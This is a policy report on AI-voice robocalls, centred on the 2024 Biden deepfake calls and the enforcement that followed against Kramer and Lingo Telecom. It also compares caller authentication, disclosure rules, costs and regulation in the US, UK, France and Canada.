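The settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024) explains how that happened. Lingo gave an A to calls from numbers it had assigned itself. Life also bought a service that let it display numbers from other carriers, and Lingo gave those calls an A too, because Life had certified that it would identify its customers and had verified their link to the numbers. Lingo also relied on earlier checks of Life and on 16 years of its calling patterns. It never checked whether Life's customers could use the number on these calls. Lingo knew Life well but not Kramer, who was two companies further back.

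In May 2024, the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million and Kramer $6 million. Lingo settled in August for $1 million, payable in four instalments according to Mondaq's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. It also agreed to check customers' identities against independent records and, as National Law Review reports, to give an A only to calls from numbers it had supplied itself. Kramer acknowledged the FCC's notice by email but didn't answer the charges, and in September the FCC imposed the full $6 million. The fine was for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, so the FCC could have imposed it even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

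In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 criminal charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) describes his defence that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never mentioned Biden's name.

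The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer. He never appeared, so the court treated their factual claims as admitted. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended $2,500 for each voter, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. She treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that he had. Another judge approved the award that November in the same court's *Order* (2025).

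Part of the award was for a missing spoken disclosure. New Hampshire requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is sending it and who is paying for it, and Kramer's message identified neither. That breach accounted for $3,000 per voter after tripling, or $9,000 in total. Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

| Party | Part in the calls | Outcome |
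|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine, September 2024; acquittal, June 2025; $22,500 civil judgment and a nationwide ban on repeating the conduct, November 2025 |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Sent the calls | Consent judgment in the civil case, May 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 calls on the network with an A | $1 million settlement with the FCC, August 2024; plaintiffs dropped their civil claims by agreement, March 2025 |

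### What a disclosure flag would have changed

A signed AI flag would probably have made little difference that night. Kramer wanted people to think they were hearing Biden, so he had no reason to declare the voice artificial. Lingo had accepted Life's general assurance about phone numbers and would presumably have accepted a similar one about voices. If the call set-up messages had included a required field for "human" or "AI", thousands of these calls might have been falsely signed as "human".

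In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the FCC argued that Lingo's false A-level attestation made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged as suspicious. A false "human" label could have had the same effect if phone companies gave it any weight.

A watermark added by ElevenLabs would have been in the recording whether or not Kramer wanted it. Voters whose phones had a matching detector might have seen a warning. The watermark would have helped investigators less, since the White House confirmed the day after the calls that the message was fake, and Pindrop, a voice-security company, traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software.

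The calls did contain one spoken notice, a sentence that Voice Broadcasting added with Kramer's permission, giving a number to call to opt out of further messages. It was the same number that Kramer had misused for the caller ID, so the notice sent complaints to someone who had nothing to do with the calls. A check that only looked for an opt-out number would have passed the message.

### Tracing a call one company at a time

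A traceback starts with a suspect call and works backwards. Beginning with the company that delivered the call, each company identifies the one that handed it over, until one names a customer. The Industry Traceback Group, a body of phone companies run by the trade group USTelecom, does this work under an FCC designation. In the Biden case, investigators did not need to know what kind of voice was on the line. The group had traced the calls to Life by January 31, ten days after they went out. On February 7, Life answered an FCC subpoena and identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer.

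This was a favourable case, because the whole chain was in the United States, the companies answered, and several federal and state agencies were working on it. The FCC acknowledges that tracebacks only work if providers respond. Congress requires a yearly report on the tracing work and on how far phone companies take part. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) sets a May 1 deadline for submitting information for the agency's next report.

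The Traceback Group sorts calls with identical or nearly identical messages into campaigns, which often contain hundreds of thousands or millions of calls, and traces examples rather than every suspect call. This works well for recorded messages, but an AI voice agent can word each conversation differently, so investigators might have to rely more on calling patterns to recognise that two calls belong to the same campaign.

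State attorneys general use these traces to build cases against phone companies. Their 51-member Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force demanded information from Lingo in August 2022 and warned it in November 2023, less than three months before the Biden calls. The task force told Lingo that about 34% of the suspicious calls linked to it in one set of data had an A attestation (Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, 2023). The task force's second warning, the *Second and Final Notice Letter* of April 2025, reported at least 630 traceback notices to Lingo since January 2019 (Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, 2025). The monthly rates below are approximate because the letter gives only minimum counts.

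| Period | Traceback notices to Lingo | Notices a month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to July 2022 | 348 | 8 |
| August 2022 to early November 2023 | 177 | 12 |
| November 2023 to early April 2025 | 105 | 6 |

The rate of notices halved after the first warning. The pressure may have worked, but each notice means only that investigators traced a call through Lingo, and they could have been tracing fewer calls or different ones.

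The Task Force also used samples of recorded calls to estimate Lingo's share of two large scams. It attributed to Lingo about 44.5 million (roughly 5%) of the 911 million calls impersonating Amazon or Apple between October 2021 and August 2024. For calls impersonating the Social Security Administration or the tax authority between January 2020 and June 2022, it attributed 149 million of 2.37 billion, or about 6%. No court has tested these estimates. But if they are even roughly right, the 3,978 calls that cost Lingo $1 million were a tiny part of the suspect traffic on its network, and it had received two warning letters over the far larger scams.

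### Cutting off a phone company

The FCC can also remove a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, which cuts it off from other US providers. Because removal doesn't require the FCC to collect any money, it is a more immediate threat than a fine to a company whose business is carrying calls.

Removing a company from the database works only if the company stays out. The FCC wrote in July 2026 that its rules must keep ahead of bad actors' ability "to enter (or re-enter)" the database. Lingo's record shows how corporate families complicate this. Lingo deleted its filing on February 26, 2024, 20 days after the FCC's cease-and-desist letter, and its parent company filed the same day. The FCC didn't accuse Lingo of evasion, and the parent's filing openly listed Lingo's trade names. But a removal order against one company would achieve little if a sister company could immediately carry the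 same calls.

Removal is also a blunt penalty for a disclosure violation. If the sales firm's provider serves 500 other businesses, removing it would interrupt all their calls because one customer hid an AI voice. A regulator would reasonably reserve removal for a provider that kept serving such customers after several warnings.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

The FCC's largest robocall penalties say little about how much money it receives.

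| Case | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rising Eagle, Texas telemarketers, about 1 billion calls | $225 million, March 2021 | The FCC refused to reconsider the fine |
| Rhodes, thousands of spoofed calls | Nearly $10 million | The Justice Department won a court judgment |
| Kramer, 9,581 calls | $6 million, September 2024 | He refuses to pay |
| Lingo, 3,978 calls | $1 million, August 2024 | The company agreed to pay in instalments |

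In Compliance's *FCC Upholds $225 Million Fine for Robocallers* describes the Rising Eagle penalty as a record. That penalty works out to about 22 cents a call, compared with $626 a call for Kramer. Of the roughly $242 million in the table, only Lingo's $1 million came with an agreement to pay. A court judgment like the one against Rhodes is stronger than an FCC order, but the government still has to find assets to collect. In the Justice Department's announcement of the Rhodes case, the local US attorney said that the person behind such calls "usually escapes accountability".

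In 2021, Geoffrey Starks, then an FCC commissioner, complained about the agency's record of collecting these fines. He wanted the FCC to agree on a timetable with the Justice Department so that the orders would be "worth the paper they're written on". Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms fraud, replied that robocallers could move abroad, so better collection in the United States would miss many of them. Fines are also infrequent. According to Commsrisk, the FCC issued no final robocall fines in 2022 and three in 2023.

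Part of the difficulty is that nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department sues and wins, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The Supreme Court relied on this on June 4, 2026, when it rejected AT&T's argument that the fines violated its right to a jury trial. *FCC v. AT&T* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that an unpaid fine accrues no interest, that refusing to pay brings no extra penalty, and that the jury doesn't have to defer to the FCC's findings. The Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until late September 2029.

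The ruling may encourage more people to refuse. A national carrier or the sales firm still has reasons to settle, since a trial is expensive and publicity could drive away customers. Those reasons matter much less to someone who has already announced that he won't pay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that runs the national Do Not Call Registry, has a better record. It has collected nearly $400 million from violators since the registry began, according to the law firm Orrick's (2026) summary of an FTC report. This shows that regulators can collect from telemarketers who have money, but the total isn't a collection rate for robocall fines because it covers more than 20 years and includes unwanted sales calls by humans.

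### Complaints have fallen, but why?

Americans complain about unwanted calls much less than they did when STIR/SHAKEN became mandatory for large phone companies in June 2021. The FTC received 2.6 million complaints in fiscal year 2025, most of them about robocalls. Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) describes that total as nearly half the 2021 volume.

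Robocall complaints to the FCC have fallen too. In Compliance's *FCC Issues Annual Robocalls Report* gives a total of 1,351,317 for 2019 to 2023, and its *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* gives 906,622 for 2020 to 2024. The second period drops 2019 and adds 2024, so if the FCC didn't revise its counts for the years in between, it received about 445,000 fewer complaints in 2024 than in 2019. The totals don't show how much of the drop came before the mandate.

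Complaints to the FTC about illegal robocalls peaked in the 2017 fiscal year, almost four years before the call-signing mandate, so signing can't have started the decline. The FTC credits law enforcement, especially its cases against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software. The FTC has an interest in that explanation, and the complaint figures alone can't confirm it. Call blocking may also have helped, and some people may have stopped answering unknown numbers or given up complaining.

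Complaints rose again in the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025), and the share of calls arriving signed in TransNexus's sample fell over almost exactly the same months. That would fit the theory that signatures reduce illegal calls, but one year is weak evidence, and TransNexus measures a different set of calls from those people complain about. The signed share has since recovered, so the 2026 complaint figures will offer a slightly better test.

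In late 2025, while opposing a plan to weaken opt-out rights, the National Consumer Law Center put the number of robocalls at more than 2.5 billion a month. Many of these calls, such as pharmacy reminders, are legal, so the total can't show how well enforcement is working. It could rise even during a successful crackdown on fraud if more clinics automated their reminders.

### Do callers give the identification the law already requires?

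Callers who play an artificial or prerecorded message must already name the responsible business at the start. This is the closest existing rule to a spoken AI disclosure requirement, because both require the caller to say a few words that may make the listener hang up.

Rising Eagle ignored this rule. FCC staff listened to nearly 2,000 of the company's messages and found that they didn't name the company or its clients at the beginning and gave no callback number, according to National Law Review. Staff also interviewed 52 people who had received the calls, and apparently none had agreed to them. The missing names were a clear violation that staff could prove by listening, but the FCC fined the company $225 million for spoofing instead.

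The FCC was already investigating Rising Eagle, so the case can't show how often ordinary companies comply. Estimating compliance among callers in general would require recordings of a representative sample of calls, including lawful ones. The case does show that a caller willing to break more serious rules won't bother to give a spoken notice.

Other illegal callers identify themselves falsely. The Task Force based its estimates on more than six million recordings and transcripts of calls in which the caller claimed to represent Amazon, Apple or a government agency. Someone checking only for a company name at the start could mark many of these calls as compliant. This is less of a problem for AI disclosure, because a fraudster gains little by falsely claiming to be a machine. Callers who violated a disclosure rule would usually do so by omitting the disclosure.

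However, a missing AI notice is harder to prove as a violation than a missing business name. Anyone who knows a message is recorded can hear that the name is missing, but a missing AI notice breaks a rule only if the voice is AI-generated, so the investigator has to establish that too. The FCC's 2024 draft rule would avoid this problem if it does require every automated message to state whether the voice is AI-generated.

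Recordings may also be scarcer. Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to leave his message on answering machines, which gave many recipients a copy. An AI voice agent that sells insurance needs to talk to a live person, and most people don't record their calls. ZipDX runs a system that records suspicious robocalls, mostly on numbers listed in the Do Not Call Registry. Its recordings would show whether an agent gave its notice, but a firm that calls only people who asked for a quote might never reach one of those numbers.

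### What the FCC proposed in 2026

The FCC put forward three sets of changes between April and July 2026, and none of them appears to have become a final rule.

The April proposal, *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), deals with originating providers and their customers. The FCC asks what identifying information providers should collect from new and renewing customers, how they should verify it and how often they should recheck it. It also asks whether high-volume callers should supply more. FCC chairman Brendan Carr complained that some providers "do the bare minimum (or worse)" (Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

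A provider that broke the customer-checking rule would face a base fine of $2,500 per call. The FCC rejected a fine per customer because a provider would then owe the same base amount whether its customer made ten illegal calls or ten million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026).

In May the FCC proposed new duties for the companies that pass calls to one another, with a penalty of $1,000 a call. A provider would have to collect and verify information about each company that sends it calls, monitor the traffic, and refuse or end service if that company was, or was likely to be, a source of illegal calls. The current rule covers only a "high volume" of illegal traffic, but National Law Review reports that the new duties would cover all illegal calls. If Congress or the FCC made undisclosed AI calls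 illegal, a provider could then have to refuse or end service even to a firm making a few hundred of them a day.

The July proposal would tighten the database. It would set new filing duties for related companies, and the FCC also wants better ways to identify and remove bad actors, keep removed companies out and audit filings. The FCC (2026) describes the database as a key instrument for finding bad actors and removing them from the network. The attorneys general, who had backed stricter checks on upstream providers, have also advised the FCC on the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

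For the calls it signed for Kramer, Lingo would owe about $4 million at $1,000 per call and $9.9 million at $2,500, but it agreed to pay $1 million. For the Amazon and Apple calls, $2,500 per call would total $111 billion on the Task Force's estimate, which no company could pay. The final amount for large campaigns would therefore depend on negotiation, and the per-call figure would mainly give the FCC more leverage.

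The nominal fine is already more than large enough to deter providers. If a provider earns one cent for carrying an illegal call, a $2,500 penalty outweighs that income when the provider expects to pay it on more than four calls in every million. The difficulty is convincing providers that they will pay at all, and the Supreme Court's ruling does not help with that.

### Pressure on providers or on callers

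The Biden case seems to support enforcing rules against providers rather than callers. Lingo settled within three months of the proposed fine and changed how it signs calls, while Kramer ignored the FCC and the civil court. A provider has an address, a certificate and a database filing that it needs to stay in business. There are also fewer providers than callers, and ZipDX's figures on the worst carriers suggest that a regulator could focus on a short list of them.

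Lingo's later record weakens the argument. In the six months before the Task Force's April 2025 letter, ZipDX identified 120 suspicious calls that Lingo had carried since the settlement. Lingo had signed every one with a C, which indicates that other companies had handed it the calls unsigned. In the 2023 data, about a third had an A. So Lingo seems to have stopped vouching for suspect calls while continuing to carry them. The Task Force saw Lingo's willingness to accept unsigned traffic as evidence of culpability. The ZipDX sample is too small and selective to show whether Lingo's total number of suspicious calls had fallen, but the drop in traceback notices suggests that it might have.

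I would not be surprised if an AI disclosure rule produced the same pattern.

A provider could have every customer sign a promise to disclose AI voices, file the promises and keep carrying the calls. As with Life's certification to Lingo, the paperwork would satisfy an auditor but wouldn't show whether the customers kept their word.

Providers would also have trouble noticing this violation. Bursts of short calls, invalid numbers and traceback notices help them identify mass fraud, but the sales firm's calls might show none of these signs, since it uses its own number and talks to people at length. Its provider would have to listen to the calls or wait for complaints. If the penalty were $2,500 a call, a cautious provider might refuse all customers that use AI voice agents, including the clinic.

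The sales firm is easier to pursue directly than Kramer was, because it has a name, an office and income, and so can't ignore a judgment as easily. Providers can help most with this kind of caller by keeping accurate customer records and handing them over quickly when an investigator asks. The April proposal on customer checks would help with that even if providers never learned to recognise an AI voice.

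## What would it cost, and who would pay?

No public estimate seems to cover the full cost of checking AI disclosure on phone calls. The best figures are for carrying signatures across older networks, and range from about $1,000 for one device to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large carrier. Prices for signed names, watermarks and detectors are much harder to find. Phone companies and speech services would pay most of the technical costs first and probably pass them on to callers and subscribers.

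### What small providers pay to sign

A phone company that signs calls needs a certificate, software that creates and checks tokens, and staff who verify customers and choose attestation levels. The FCC does not estimate any of these costs in the cost analysis for its 2026 proposal. It expects the stricter rules to cost little for providers that already take their duties seriously. It asks commenters what the costs are, how they differ by type of provider, and how to reduce them for small providers.

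The expectation is reasonable for companies that already check their customers, but most of the benefit would have to come from companies that don't, and their costs could be much higher. The FCC also concedes that providers may lose revenue if illegal calls stop, though it thinks legitimate calls will eventually increase as trust returns.

The FCC has helped small providers before, giving those with up to 100,000 lines two extra years to start signing calls. It later cut the extension to one year for providers without their own networks.

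Adding an AI flag to a token that a provider already signs should cost much less than setting up the signing system. Checking whether the flag is true would be the expensive part.

### Bridging the older networks

Two suppliers gave the FCC prices for the gateway devices that some providers would need to connect to internet-based networks. TelcoBridges put them at about $1,000 to $40,000, depending on capacity, and TransNexus said they start at about $7,000. USTelecom, the carriers' trade group, replied that some of the methods could cost one unnamed member hundreds of millions of dollars. That company might need new equipment at virtually every older switch, or new links to each one.

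The suppliers want to sell gateways and the carriers don't want to buy them, so the suppliers have a reason to understate the cost and the carriers to overstate it. The figures may not conflict, since the suppliers priced single devices and the carrier priced a whole network. But even at $40,000 each, $200 million would buy 5,000 gateways, so the carrier's estimate makes sense only if the carrier has a great many old switches or has to build new links.

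Small companies pay more per customer. A $7,000 gateway costs a rural company with 1,000 lines $7 a line, while a $40,000 gateway costs a company with 100,000 lines 40 cents a line, excluding staff and installation. Aureon, an Iowa network operator, told the FCC that sending tokens through shared databases is cheaper for small and rural providers than fitting the information into the older signalling. About 50 of TransNexus's customers already had the database method switched on, and both suppliers said installation can take only a few days.

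The FCC proposed a two-year deadline and largely disregarded these prices in its analysis. It reasons that the law will eventually make providers pay for some method, so only the timing is undecided. The drawback of acting now is then the risk that a better method appears later, which the agency considers small. This reasoning overlooks carriers that are about to retire their old equipment. A carrier that plans to finish its move to IP in three years could avoid the whole cost of a bridge if the FCC let it wait.

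Phone companies pay one another to connect calls, and the FCC (2026) says the rules on these payments may also encourage some carriers to keep their old TDM networks. In February it proposed phasing out the remaining charges, so that carriers would recover their costs from their own customers instead of from each other, and asked whether any would need help replacing the income. If the proposal succeeds, rural subscribers may pay part of the cost of modernisation, unless a subsidy covers it.

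### Names and logos on the screen

A business that wants its signed name and logo to appear on the called person's phone first needs someone to confirm its identity. It may then pay a fee for each call that carries the information, and carriers and phone makers have to support the display. There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost if a disclosure rule required it of every business that uses AI.

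A fixed vetting fee would cost small callers more per call. If vetting cost $500 a year, a clinic that makes 1,000 calls a year would pay 50 cents per call, while a pharmacy chain that makes 10 million would pay 0.005 cents.

Such fees are probably a minor concern for the sales firm. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the firm $8 a call in lost sales, and a signed flag would have to be extremely expensive to cost as much.

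### Watermarks and detectors

Speech services don't appear to publish a price for watermarking a live call, but researchers' timings allow a rough estimate. The CRAW watermark takes 171 milliseconds per clip. If a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, that works out to about 0.014 cents per clip, or about 0.7 cents for a call with 50 clips. Token-based watermarks may cost less. For a live agent, CRAW's delay could matter more than its cost.

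Detection could cost more than marking, because someone has to check human calls as well as AI ones. At the speed of CallShield's detector, one computer about as powerful as a phone could monitor about ten calls at once. A network with a million calls in progress would need the equivalent of 100,000 such computers, and more if it had to look for several companies' watermarks.

The same detector would use about a tenth of the processor's time during a call if it ran on the called person's phone. Running it there would spare the phone company the expense, but phone makers would have to install and update the detector, and people with old handsets would not have it.

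### Where the $13.5 billion comes from

The FCC's main estimate, from a 2020 order, is that wide use of STIR/SHAKEN would bring benefits of at least $13.5 billion a year. That total includes $3 billion for wasted time and nuisance, based on 30 billion illegal calls a year at 10 cents each. The other $10.5 billion is for fraud, a figure that apparently came from a consumer survey by the caller-ID app Truecaller.

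In its 2025 proposal, the FCC says robocalls cost $13.5 billion "in 2020 alone". But it adopted the order on March 31, 2020, so the figure can't be a count of that year's losses.

The fraud component is also very uncertain. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites two newer figures: losses that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission, and a survey by the call-screening company Hiya in which 15% of people had lost money, with an average US loss of $682. The last row of the table assumes that the 15% holds for about 267 million US adults.

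| Estimate | Yearly loss to phone fraud | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, 2024 | $948 million | Victims' reports |
| FCC, 2020 | $10.5 billion | Apparently a consumer survey |
| Hiya, 2026 | About $27 billion | Consumer survey, scaled up |

Many victims never report a fraud, so the first figure is too low. Surveys can overstate losses, because scaling the answers up to a whole country magnifies the errors of a few people who misremember a loss.

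A bigger problem is calling the $13.5 billion a "floor", because it is an estimate of all the harm from illegal calls, and signing would have to stop every one of them to deliver that benefit. Nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned, and some illegal callers get an A-level attestation. A more cautious approach would be to calculate how small an improvement would justify the cost. If better signing prevented 1% of the harm, it would save $135 million a year, which would cover a $200 million network upgrade in about a year and a half. It would take much longer if several carriers each had to spend that much.

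None of this measures the benefit of AI disclosure. If the sales firm had to disclose that its caller was an AI, fewer customers would be misled, but the fraudster's victims would lose as much as before. To justify a disclosure flag, an agency would need a separate estimate of what people gain from knowing that the caller is a machine.

### Britain chose cheaper measures

Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator, consulted in 2023 on a signing scheme similar to STIR/SHAKEN and decided against it in February 2024. Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) explains that foreign phone companies don't have to follow UK rules, so most calls from abroad would carry only the name of the UK company that let them in. Signing would also do little to stop scammers abroad who display UK mobile numbers, because the network can't easily distinguish them from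 British customers on holiday. Ofcom added that the scheme would be complex, costly and slow to introduce, but gave no figure in pounds.

The industry's objections also included few figures. NICC, which sets UK telecoms standards, thought the scheme was feasible "though at huge financial and resource cost", and suggested that those who benefit could contribute. Banks would be an obvious candidate, since they reimburse many fraud victims. Three UK, a mobile network, called the scheme "a step change in complexity and cost" from existing measures. The telecoms companies that objected would have had to pay for the scheme, while consumer groups generally supported it.

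Comms Council UK (2023), a trade body, made a better argument. It said that today's level of fraud is the wrong baseline for Ofcom to judge signing against. Cheaper measures might achieve part of the reduction in fraud that signing would. The FCC's $13.5 billion figure has the same weakness.

Some British evidence supports the cheaper measures. TalkTalk told Ofcom that calls to its contact centres fell by about 60% after it began blocking calls from abroad that carried UK landline numbers. BT said similar blocking stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month. These are the companies' own figures, and blocking a call doesn't necessarily prevent a fraud.

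Scammers seem to have adapted by displaying mobile numbers instead. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) reports that calls arriving from abroad with UK mobile numbers outnumbered those known to be genuine by about six to one. From July 15, 2027, Ofcom will expect UK phone companies to hide the number on such calls unless they can verify it. People will still receive the calls, but may trust them less. In a survey, 24% of phone users said they would probably answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a hidden one.

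Ofcom expects this to cost little, and BT and VodafoneThree agree. Ofcom dropped a second measure, which would have sent more travellers' calls through their home networks for checking, because customers would ultimately have paid for it. It estimates that phone scams cost the UK about £200 million a year, or roughly £3 a person. The FCC's fraud estimate is about $32 a person, but most of the gap probably comes from the methods, since Ofcom started from bank data rather than a survey.

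Britain's choice to do without signed tokens makes sense for reducing number spoofing, but it leaves UK calls with nowhere to put a signed AI flag. It also means investigators have to trace calls from company to company, and Ofcom notes that some providers keep call records for only a few days.

### France and Canada chose authentication

A French law passed in July 2020 requires phone companies to authenticate caller numbers and cut off calls that fail the check. The deadline passed in 2023 without enforcement, and the general rollout began only in October 2024. By late 2025, Arcep, the French regulator, said every French operator was using the system.

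Complaints have still risen sharply. The totals below come from The Connexion's *Reports of scam calls in France more than double in a year*, and the spoofing figures from Arcep's *Lutte contre les appels frauduleux* (2026).

| Year | All reports of unwanted or spoofed calls and messages | Reports of spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,426 | – |
| 2023 | 2,029 | 531 |
| 2024 | 10,973 | – |
| 2025 | 23,383 | More than 19,000 |

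These figures show that a legal duty to cut off unauthenticated calls hasn't solved the problem of spoofing. They don't show that authentication made it worse, because reports had already risen fivefold in 2024, and the rollout covered only the last three months of that year. More people may also have learned where to complain. Many of the complaints come from people whose numbers appeared on a stranger's calls and who then heard from angry recipients.

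A survey also suggests that the problem is common, but Arcep reports the result inconsistently. Its press release says 43% of consumers had their number spoofed at least once in three months, while the survey document, Arcep (2026), says at least once a month.

Arcep blames fraudsters' skill at getting round the rules. In January 2026 it opened an inquiry covering every operator that holds French numbers, to find out which ones carry the spoofed calls and whether they authenticate numbers properly. That month, French operators had to start hiding unauthenticated French mobile numbers on calls from abroad, which are the largest gap in call signing. Britain disagreed with France about signing but adopted almost the same remedy for these calls.

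Canada followed the American model. Its regulator, the CRTC, has required STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based calls since November 30, 2021, reasoning that a verified number helps people decide which calls to trust. Canada doesn't seem to have published a total cost or a count of spoofed calls before and after the change, so its experience can't settle the disagreement between Britain and France. Ireland's regulator sided with Britain in 2023, partly because the standard works only on IP networks.

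### Costs for deaf callers

Some of the burden falls on people who have no say in the matter. A deaf person can phone someone through a video relay service by signing to an interpreter, who speaks to the other person. The relay company places the spoken part of the call through an ordinary phone company, which must decide what attestation to give it.

Convo, a video relay company, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C-level attestation, and that Convo had no affordable way to prevent this. Hamilton Relay said that different phone companies give its calls different attestation levels because they interpret the rules differently. Relay companies say they can't sign the calls themselves because they don't qualify for the token needed to get a certificate.

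US rules require video relay users to have their identity and address verified, so they have passed stricter checks than most callers. Yet the phone system may give their calls a low attestation. The FCC has asked whether to require an A-level attestation for relay calls, and whether criminals could exploit such a rule. The risk seems manageable, because there are few relay companies and the FCC has to certify them. An AI disclosure system would need a similar exception from the start, or a relay user with a synthetic voice could get both a low attestation and an AI warning on the same call.

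### Costs for honest businesses

A business can pay to have its calls signed and still have them labeled as spam. The FCC says the investment often loses its value when a call loses its signature on an older network. Call forwarding can cause the same problem. If a patient calls a clinic at night and the clinic forwards the call to a doctor's mobile, the call may arrive without the proper headers, and the doctor's phone company may block or label it. T-Mobile raised this problem, and the FCC asked how common it is, which suggests that nobody has a good count.

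Small firms that use AI voice agents are especially exposed to failed calls. They usually rent the whole service, so they don't choose the codec, route or signing company, but they lose the customer if the call fails. No study appears to have measured these losses.

A plumber in Leeds, for example, might rent an AI voice agent that shows a UK mobile number but runs in a data centre abroad. Under the new UK rule, the phone network could hide that number from July 2027, even though the plumber is entitled to use it. As Ofcom points out, such services can use landline numbers or authorised routes into the country, but the plumber's supplier has to arrange this. If it doesn't, and people behave as they said they would in Ofcom's survey, about 70 fewer of every 1,000 customers who don't recognise the number would pick up.
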